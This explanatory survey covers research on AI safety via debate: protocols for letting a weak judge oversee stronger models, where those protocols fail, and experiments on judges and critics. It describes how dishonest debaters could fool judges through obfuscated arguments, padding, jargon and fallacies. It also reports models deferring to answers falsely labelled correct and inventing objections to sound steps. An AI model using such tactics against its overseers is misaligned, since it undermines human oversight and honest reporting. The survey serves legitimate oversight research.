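*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge needs to read.

Suppose the answer to a question comes from a million simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The proponent writes down the result of every operation, and the critic names one that it says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation the critic named, because 20 bits can distinguish about a million possibilities. The judge then reads three more, which are the two inputs to that operation and its claimed result. If the operation is "1 if both inputs are 1", the inputs are 1 and 0, and the proponent wrote 1, the critic wins. In general, for a computation of s operations,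 the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. A thousand times as many operations adds only about ten bits. The judge can't do much better than this, because any question whose answer depends on all of n input bits requires reading at least log₂(n) of them.

This result doesn't reduce the work the critic must do to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, and count neither their work nor the length of the transcript. In the example, the judge reads 23 bits because the critic has already found the bad operation among a million. The researchers leave open how that figure would change if the debaters had limited computing power.

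Suppose checking a step costs the critic one cent and the judge $20. If an argument grows from 1,000 steps to a million, the most the critic might spend rises from $10 to $10,000, while the judge still spends $20 because it checks only one step. If only one of the million steps is wrong and the critic can afford to check 50,000, it has a 5% chance of finding the error. The other 95% of the time, the judge accepts a wrong conclusion even though it makes no mistake in its own check.

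For an argument of 1,000 steps with one error, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the critic has to do | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks by the judge | Nothing | Check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding the error |
| Refereed delegation | Carry out the whole computation | Compare about 10 pairs of results and redo one step |
| The original debate proposal | Know which part is wrong in every round | Check one simple claim |
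| Doubly-efficient debate | Check up to 1,000 written steps | Check one step, or ask several people about it |

Developers who report that a debate protocol is efficient should say whose effort they measured. A protocol that requires little work from the judge is useful only if the critic is likely to find the error.

### How well AI systems find the first error

Recent tests suggest that AI systems are much better at noticing that an argument is wrong than at finding where it goes wrong.

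Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested eight models on 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Three AI models wrote the solutions in numbered steps. The researchers combined labels from physicists and other AI models to identify the first false step, if any, in each solution. They found errors, none of them planted, in 107 solutions, 24 of which still reached the right answer.

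Each of the eight models had to decide whether a solution contained an error and, if so, name the first false step. The researchers ran the test without the correct final answer and then with it. On average, the models did as follows on the 107 flawed solutions:

| Result | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Named a step that was too early | 14.7% | 11.0% |
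| Named a step that was too late | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Reported no error or named no step | 38.3% | 16.5% |

When given the correct answer, the models missed far fewer flawed solutions, but they still identified the faulty step less than 40% of the time. A final answer that differs from the correct one shows that the solution contains an error, but not where it is.

The task is hard partly because people don't always agree on which step is the first wrong one. When the physicists' labels and the AI labels both marked a step, they matched only 51% of the time. The models did better on the 19 solutions where both sets of labels and the final decision agreed, naming the right step 38% of the time without the correct answer and 63% with it. A judge who requires the critic to name the exact step may therefore demand more precision than experts can provide.

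Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the models flawed solutions with wrong answers and told them that those answers were correct. The share of solutions in which the models reported an error was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had earlier found the exact wrong step without help, it now reported no error.

Conversely, when the researchers gave the models sound solutions along with a wrong answer that they described as correct, reports of errors rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new reports, the model blamed a particular step in the reasoning instead of the final answer. This is a bad sign for debates in which developers assign a critic to attack a conclusion, because the critic may produce a specific and plausible objection to a sound step even when the conclusion is right. However, the models in the experiment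 weren't debating and hadn't been trained to win.

Mathematical proofs are a more favourable case. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones, all written by an older model, GPT-4o, and labelled by experts. A model had to name the first wrong step or say that the proof was correct. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer for 72.3% of the olympiad-style proofs and 75.0% of the university-level ones.

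The researchers then built a system that splits each step into smaller inferences, picks out the suspicious ones, and translates some of them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The system also checks whether the translation still means the same as the original. Otherwise the computer might prove a different statement and miss the error. With this system, GPT-5.4's scores rose to 81.4% and 84.5%. On the olympiad proofs, the parts of the system contributed as follows:

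| Model and method | Correctly judged whether the proof was sound | Also named the right step if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4, full system | 93.7% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.4, without splitting the steps | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with looser checks on the translation | 86.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 76.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, full system | 89.1% | 74.0% |

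With the full system, the small model Qwen3.5-9B slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 working alone. Without the splitting, or with looser checks on the translation, GPT-5.4 did worse than it did alone. Locating the error was still harder than recognizing that a proof was flawed. With the full system, GPT-5.4 got 18.6% of olympiad proofs wrong, and in about two-thirds of those it correctly rejected the proof but named the wrong step.

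These scores aren't comparable with the 26% for physics, because they include sound proofs, which a model only had to label error-free. GPT-4o's mistakes may also be easier to find than those of newer models. Much of the wage analysis, such as the choice of comparison group, has no equivalent in Lean.

Neither test shows how well a critic would find an error among 1,000 steps. The flawed physics solutions typically had 10 to 13 steps. Before relying on a critic, developers should measure how its success changes with the length of the argument, for example by testing it on analyses of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps that contain similar errors.

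The physics results are also a reason not to hold the critic strictly to the rule that it must name the first mistake. Even when given the correct answer, the models failed to name the right step in about 62% of flawed solutions. When they named a step that was too late, the rule would have treated them as accepting the real mistake as sound. The judge could instead let the critic name several steps but, because it can make only a few checks, penalize the critic for each named step that turns out to be sound.

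Giving the critic credit for naming a step next to the wrong one would help less than it seems. When Yeadon and colleagues accepted any answer within one step of the error, the score of models working without the correct answer rose by 11 percentage points, while the score from random guessing would have risen by 14.

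## Deciding the case when nobody can find the flaw

Sometimes nobody can find an error, and the judge still has to give a verdict. In the wage debate, for example, both AI systems might have good reason to think that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which step is wrong. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2019, when they tested debate with people in place of AI systems.

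### Debates about physics

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which people stood in for very capable models. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other argued for a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer, and the team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time.

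At first, the debaters exchanged short statements. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably pick the right answer, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore made each round focus on a single claim from the previous one. It also needed a default verdict, so it treated an argument as correct unless the other side could show a flaw in it.

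A dishonest debater could exploit this default with a very long argument that was slightly wrong. Barnes found an example while arguing both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

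For later debates, Barnes and Christiano picked judges who answered five out of five reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who found the physics hard. But as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could still make an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

### Why false arguments looked like true ones

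Barnes and Christiano call these arguments obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and three other conditions hold:

- A few flawed steps are enough to make the whole argument fail.
- The argument is so long that a simple search would probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest critic can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

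The trouble is that some arguments for right answers are also long, and a few errors would ruin them too. A dishonest critic can claim that such an argument contains a flaw that it can't find. The judge then sees almost the same debate in both cases:

| | Long argument for a wrong answer | Long argument for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The proponent's position | A flaw is very unlikely | A flaw is very unlikely |
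| The critic's position | There is a flaw somewhere | There is a flaw somewhere |
| Honest side | Critic | Proponent |
| Result of checking one step | Almost always right | Always right |

The judge could tell a sound argument from one with a hidden flaw if the proponent of the right answer could show that the critic would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes and Christiano's problem arises when the proponent can't show this, perhaps because it is relying on intuition from having seen many similar cases.

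Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but if an honest debater could always tell which, it could factor the number. The judge might still see through the trick, because the honest debater could explain that a proof of the quick test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They found no such obvious difference in the physics arguments. One of their arguments for a right answer had reached about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out.

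Honest debaters make long arguments because experts, like models that rely on learned patterns, often reach answers in ways that a layperson can't check. A physicist who solves a problem by recognising its type still has to give the judge a chain of simple claims, and she may be no better than anyone else at finding an error in that chain.

These debates are good evidence that the problem can occur, but they don't show how common it is. Barnes and Christiano gave examples but did not count how often judges chose wrongly, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later suggested that the honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

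### Why neither default verdict works

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 debates about analyses of 1,000 steps each. Half of the analyses are sound, and each of the others has one bad step that neither debater can locate. In every debate, the critic says that there is a flaw somewhere, and the judge checks 50 steps at random. The judge will find the bad step in about 25 of the 500 flawed analyses. If the judge accepts every analysis in which no flaw turns up, they will accept about 475 wrong conclusions. If they reject every analysis that might still contain a flaw, they will reject all 500 sound ones. Tossing a coin would only trade some errors of one kind for errors of the other.

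Training would probably make either default worse. Proponents can learn to write arguments too long to search if the judge accepts by default, and critics can learn to allege a hidden flaw in everything if the judge rejects by default.

Knowing the critic's detection rate doesn't help the judge, because the rate is close to zero for these flaws. A rule that places the burden of proof on the side that can prove its case more easily would usually place it on the proponent, because refutation takes so much work, but then the right answers lose.

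Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a wrong conclusion. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust, meaning that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are. This was a big retreat from the hope that debate could settle questions whose full arguments are far too long to write out. In complexity theory terms, they thought that debaters with realistic computing power could help the judge solve only problems in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly using random numbers.

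### Making the critic give probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the critic to find the flaw. The critic, which they call the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be right. The proponent, which they call the prover, then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. The debate works as follows:

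1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely the claim is to be true. The more the estimator agrees with the answer, the more likely the prover is to get a small starting reward.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. This also fixes how likely each sub-claim is to be true by itself.
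4. The software picks a combination at random using these probabilities and works out what it implies for the larger claim. The prover gains points if the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses one sub-claim to debate next, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the new estimate.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimate was from the truth and whether it predicted the direction of the error.

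The estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's. Suppose a wrong conclusion rests on ten steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator answers that the conclusion is false and gives each step a 90% chance of being right. The prover has to find an error in these estimates. If it challenges the estimate for step 4 as too low, it gains 0.1 points when the step is right and loses 0.9 when it is wrong. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it is also 0 if the prover challenges the estimate as too high. The prover also gets no starting reward, because the estimator disagreed with its answer.

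If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins. Under the earlier rules, the honest critic had to guess which of the ten steps was false, but under these rules it only has to admit that it doesn't know.

### When an honest prover can win

The same doubts could defeat an honest prover, so the guarantee for the prover requires a stable argument. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose some of the sub-claims change from true to false, or the reverse, at random, and each has at most a probability ε of changing. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

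probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The points at stake grow each round by a factor of ρ, which is set in advance, so an honest prover that eventually catches the estimator in a lie can win back more than it lost earlier.

For example, suppose that ρ is 4 and the prover splits its claim only once. If the estimator agrees that the claim is true, the prover's starting reward is 1/4² = 0.0625 points. Suppose also that the claim is true and depends on 100 steps that must all be right. A dishonest estimator can say that the claim is false because exactly one step is wrong, and give each step a 99% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent with one another, so the prover gains nothing until the last round. The judge then confirms that a step is right, which earns the prover only 0.01 points, so the estimator does better by lying than by agreeing.

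Lying no longer helps if the claim is that most of 99 papers support some conclusion, and 66 of them do. To stay consistent with "most papers don't support it", the estimator has to suppose that 17 of the 66 are wrong. If it spreads this doubt evenly, it gives each of the 66 about a 74% chance of being right. The prover picks one, the judge confirms it, and the prover gains about 0.26 points, well above 0.0625.

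If d is the number of times the prover splits a claim, the two honest sides have these guarantees:

| Honest side | What it needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | A ρ-stable argument and the right answer to every sub-claim | An average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is |
| Estimator | Somewhat more computing than the prover | Over many questions, it can keep the prover's average score to about the share of questions the prover answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1) |

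A prover that is right 60% of the time scores at most about 60% of what it could score by always being right. The estimator's guarantee holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable. Developers can use the prover's average score to see whether training has worked.

"Somewhat more computing" is true only if the prover splits each claim into a few parts. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the prover would have to divide the 99 papers into smaller groups over several rounds. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so the judge may not be able to tell who is right in a particular debate.

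An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, such as the chance that step 60 is right if step 20 is. Chen, Li and Xun, three of its co-authors, found the error and fixed it. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each step is right on its own. Claims based on the earlier version therefore need some care. In particular, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reported a proof that claims with enough independent evidence have stable arguments. The July 2026 paper leaves open which kinds of problem have stable arguments.

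### Testing how sensitive an argument is

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that doesn't need probabilities from the critic. The proponent splits its claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The critic can then show that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few errors would overturn the conclusion, in which case the proponent loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, and the proponent has to defend it the same way. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks whichever sub-claim is left.

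Their measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if the proponent were wrong about all of them and about nothing else. If these blocks never overlapped, the measure would simply count them. They usually do overlap, so the calculation gives each block B a weight w_B and makes the total weight as large as possible, while ensuring that no sub-claim is in blocks whose weights add up to more than 1:

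fbs = max Σ_B w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1

If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, each step is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so its fractional block sensitivity is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so the two protocols work for the same arguments.

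For a majority vote, the sensitivity is the number of supporting papers divided by the smallest number that would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Suppose the proponent says that 66 of 99 papers support its claim. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to bring the number down to 49, which is no longer a majority, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4. If the proponent says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, one error is enough, so the sensitivity is 50.

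| Papers said to support the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

The critic can also use the sensitivity to work out its chance of catching a lie. If the claim about 66 papers is false, picking one of them at random exposes it with a probability of at least 1 divided by the sensitivity, or about one in four. For other kinds of argument, the critic can use the same calculation to decide how often to pick each sub-claim. It only has to understand how the argument fits together, and doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

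When the evidence has several levels, the chances of finding the flaw at each level multiply. Suppose each paper's claim rests on 99 smaller pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, with a sensitivity of 4 at every level. If the original claim is false, one run of the debate has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of exposing it, and 191 runs have a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 pieces of evidence. With a sensitivity of 50 at each level, the chance per run could be as low as 1 in 125,000.

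This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. An honest proponent with a suitable argument always wins, whatever the critic does. Given enough runs, an honest critic can expose any false claim, however powerful the proponent is. These guarantees hold for each question separately instead of on average. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the best estimator may depend in complicated ways on the prover it faces.

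### Why a cleverer protocol may not help

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose an argument has d levels with a sensitivity of at least ρ at every level, and no two of its final sub-claims ask the judge the same question. Any method that gives the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, must ask at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, this is 0.9 × 64, or at least 58 questions. Their own protocol needs a number of runs that grows at the same rate, so no other method can do much better on the same argument.

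Any plan for asking questions leaves some sub-claims unlikely to be checked. If the argument is very sensitive, some set of errors among those sub-claims will overturn the conclusion, and the plan will probably miss all of them. This is true even if an honest critic sees the whole argument and helps the judge. The bound applies to the total number of questions the two ask, so moving work from the judge to the critic doesn't avoid it.

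However, the proof treats human judgment as a black box: the debaters and the judge can learn what a person would say about a sub-claim only by asking. Complexity theorists have much more powerful ways to check a computation when they know how it works inside. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could use such methods on human judgment, because that would be like reading the code of a person's mind. They leave open whether a weaker form of the assumption would allow better protocols, and whether a critic that can solve the same problems as the proponent could use that ability to its advantage.

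### Correct arguments that lose

Both protocols rule against some correct arguments, and long proofs are the clearest example. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each is essential, its sensitivity is 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the proof in half doesn't help, because each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but ten splits multiply to 2^10 = 1,024. If the rules allow three levels with a sensitivity of at most 4, the longest such proof that can pass has 4³ = 64 steps. The 100-step wage analysis would lose even if every step was right, unless its conclusion would still hold with some steps wrong.

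The proponent might be able to find a sturdier argument. Suppose it replaces the 100 essential steps with 20 short comparisons of five steps each, each showing that wages rose, and the judge agrees that the conclusion holds if more than half of them are right. At least ten comparisons must be wrong to overturn it, so the sensitivity is 20/10 = 2 at the first level and 5 within each comparison. If the conclusion is wrong, checking one step at random then has at least a 1 in 10 chance of finding an error, compared with 1 in 100 for the original analysis. But 20 comparisons that use the same unsuitable workers don't amount to 20 pieces of evidence, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether human judges can tell when evidence is independent.

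Li and colleagues argue that the restriction is natural. If each step depends on a person's rough judgment and one mistake would overturn the conclusion, they think the judge should be very suspicious of the argument. This seems right for the choice of comparison groups, but it is less convincing for mathematics, where people often have good reason to trust long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical sub-claims in Lean, so that the debate only has to settle the rest. If a computer could check 80 of the 100 steps in the wage analysis, the sensitivity would fall from 100 to 20.

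They also argue that a debate should err on the side of safety. Since the judge can't tell a correct delicate argument from an obfuscated one, rejecting both loses some useful answers but doesn't reward false ones. Which error is worse depends on the decision. If an official would do much more harm by cancelling a useful programme than by continuing a useless one, the official shouldn't treat a lost debate as a reason to cancel.

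In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was to avoid also ignoring honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. She also pointed out that stability rules out any argument in which errors can build up, including proofs that need every step. Her comments were on the earlier version, but this objection applies equally to the corrected definition and to the October protocol.

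Barnes would prefer a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there was one. For example, mathematicians can sometimes see quickly whether a lemma, a smaller result used in a proof, is false. If a judge could confirm that the debaters had this ability, their failure to find a flaw in a long proof would be good evidence that the proof is correct. Nobody has yet shown how a judge could confirm this in general.

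Another objection is that the prover may know about a flaw that the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. The October protocol is safer in this respect because the critic chooses at random and doesn't have to match the prover's knowledge.

Both protocols also depend on the judge being right about the last sub-claim. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims. Over 191 runs of the October protocol, an honest proponent has about an 85% chance of losing at least once. The judge could decide by the share of runs lost instead, but with three levels and a sensitivity of 4, a false claim might lose only about 2.5% of runs, compared with 1% for a true one. Telling them apart reliably would take many more runs.

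### Whether AI systems can learn to debate this way

A proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof for prover-estimator debate constructs the estimator's strategy by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. They show only that the finished strategy would take a limited amount of computation to run.

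Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such debaters on questions about long reading passages. The prover and the estimator were both copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and two stronger models served as the judge. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, because the theory requires an estimator that has adapted to the current prover.

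The training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could see the passage.

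Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, not just on scale. Their evidence for this is weak because, by their own account, the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. A prover that can't split a claim sensibly never reaches the problem the protocol is meant to solve. Still, the experiment shows that developers can't expect the scoring rules alone to produce good debaters.

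Most theories of debate assume that the debaters already know which arguments the judge will accept. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue that the theory should instead centre on how debaters learn this. In their model, two debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the correct answer.

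A badly chosen goal can stop the debaters from learning. In one example, the proposer has two possible arguments. One settles the matter correctly whatever the critic replies, while the other leaves the verdict up to the critic. If the critic's only goal is to limit its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, because a perfect proposer would beat it every time. The critic may therefore always reply in a way that lets the proposer win. The pair can then settle on a wrong answer and keep repeating it, so that on average at least a quarter of the answers are wrong. If the critic instead tries to avoid losing debates it could have won, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many rounds they play.

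Even with this better goal, opposed debaters can do worse than cooperative ones. Lechner and colleagues construct a case where opponents may be wrong half the time, while debaters who work together to find the truth make at most one mistake. The result is important for the theory but hard to apply to models that developers don't trust, because developers set models against each other when they can't assume that the models share the goal of finding the truth.

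Lechner and colleagues also find that a few errors by the judge can cause many errors in learning. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. For some problems, k wrong verdicts then lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels would add only about k mistakes plus some smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues constructed these problems to prove that this can happen, so we don't know how often it would happen in real training. Li and colleagues expect their own protocol to be easier to train than prover-estimator debate, because honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does, but they haven't tested this with real models.

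## Testing whether a judge applies the rules

A burden of proof has no effect unless the judge follows it. A judge instructed to presume that the programme did nothing for wages, to let routine steps stand until the critic gives a reason against them, and to ignore length may still side with whichever debater sounded more certain. Developers therefore have to test whether the judge, human or model, applies the rules.

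Most experiments have tested the broader question of whether debate helps judges at all. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the early results, from 2023 and 2024, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything.

### Judges who already hold a belief

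A judge's earlier belief works like a presumption that nobody assigned. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can overcome such a belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three short turns each, and the judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The study included 507 people, and AI judges gave more than 75,000 verdicts.

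The table shows the share of correct choices. The AI judges in it had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
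| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People who questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This is encouraging for debate, but the people who read debates started below 50%, so even guessing the second time would have raised their score. The larger AI models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little.

Another part of the study comes closer to testing a burden rule. The researchers told AI judges to hold a general belief, right or wrong, and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, which is almost what a developer might write to make a judge apply a presumption. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the wrong belief, it chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. Both models therefore usually kept the wrong belief, even after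 a debate in which one side was telling the truth. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated the two halves of the instruction as contradictory. A judge told to presume that the training had no effect could also mistake the presumption for an order.

Adding more AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, and when copies of one model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from five models from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different invented backgrounds, though, so the mix of models may not explain the gain. Among human judges, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence worked best and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

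### Judges who respond to presentation

Rules about burdens assume that the judge responds to reasons. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) tested how far presentation alone can move a verdict. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, including fallacies, or repeatedly returning to an early piece of information. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

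The changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single types of change ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues had also shown each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure how much ordinary jargon or padding sways people. They may better indicate what a trained debater could do, because training also selects for whatever sways the judge.

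People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the order was fixed within each of the four stories, and the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

After giving their verdicts, 88 people correctly identified which side the researchers had rewritten. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the tricks may have protected them, or they may have been more willing to call a side biased once they had decided against it. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Developers could test whether asking judges to name the decisive evidence before they choose a winner makes them more accurate.

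### Comparing a judge with a formal rule

Some theories of argument calculate how well a claim survives its objections, which gives researchers something to compare a judge with. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, used a method called QuAD, short for Quantitative Argumentation Debate. Every argument starts with the same score, 0.5. Arguments that support it raise the score, and arguments that attack it lower it. With a single attacker and no supporters, the rule is

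new score = starting score × (1 − attacker's score)

Suppose the proponent says that its comparison group was suitable, and the critic objects that the trainees had volunteered. The proponent's argument falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the proponent then attacks the objection by showing that the other workers had volunteered too, the objection falls to 0.25, and the original argument recovers to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. An answered objection therefore counts for less, as most burden rules require.

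Sanayei and colleagues asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, to rank the arguments in 19 short online debates and in the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models saw the arguments in order but weren't told which ones attacked or supported which. The researchers compared the models' rankings with QuAD's by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the short debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain request and 0.46 with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. With the same help, the correlation was 0.33 for the act with 39 arguments. An argument's length and position also influenced the models' rankings.

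Newer models may do better. A model that disagrees with QuAD isn't necessarily wrong, because the equal starting scores ignore how good each argument is. If the judge knows that the trainees did volunteer, that objection deserves more weight than a guess. The comparison tests whether a judge keeps track of attacks and replies, but a judge could do that well and still reach the wrong verdict.

### Whether a debater's confidence helps the judge

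A judge who can't follow an argument has good reason not to trust the more confident debater. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models and privately asked each debater after every round how likely it was to win. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher, though only one could win.

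Models also grew more confident when they debated copies of themselves. Even when the instructions said that each side had exactly a 50% chance of winning, their average confidence rose from 50% to 57.1%. Asking the debaters to consider why they might lose reduced the increase to about 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the original debates.

The study couldn't show whether the more confident debater was right more often, because nobody knew which debater should have won. AI jurors disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The debaters were also estimating their chances of winning rather than whether a claim was true, and they weren't rewarded for accuracy. The judge should ignore a debater's probabilities until developers have checked them against known answers.

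The judge's own confidence may be more useful. In Carro and colleagues' study, the people who judged debates were correct in 61.3% of all their verdicts, and in 74.0% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An official could use confidence to decide which cases need a second look, but only 27.6% of the verdicts had a confidence of at least 85.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

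If judges are this easily led, it might be better to give them less to judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing debate with a conversation in which two models try to find the truth together. Each reads the other's argument, identifies the central point of disagreement, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gives the final answer.

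The case for this is strongest when the judge is weak. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the right answer from two that are still in dispute. In a debate neither side may give way, so the judge's accuracy is about q. In a conversation, let t be the share of cases in which both models settle on the right answer, and u the share in which they still disagree. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, accuracy is about

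t + u × q

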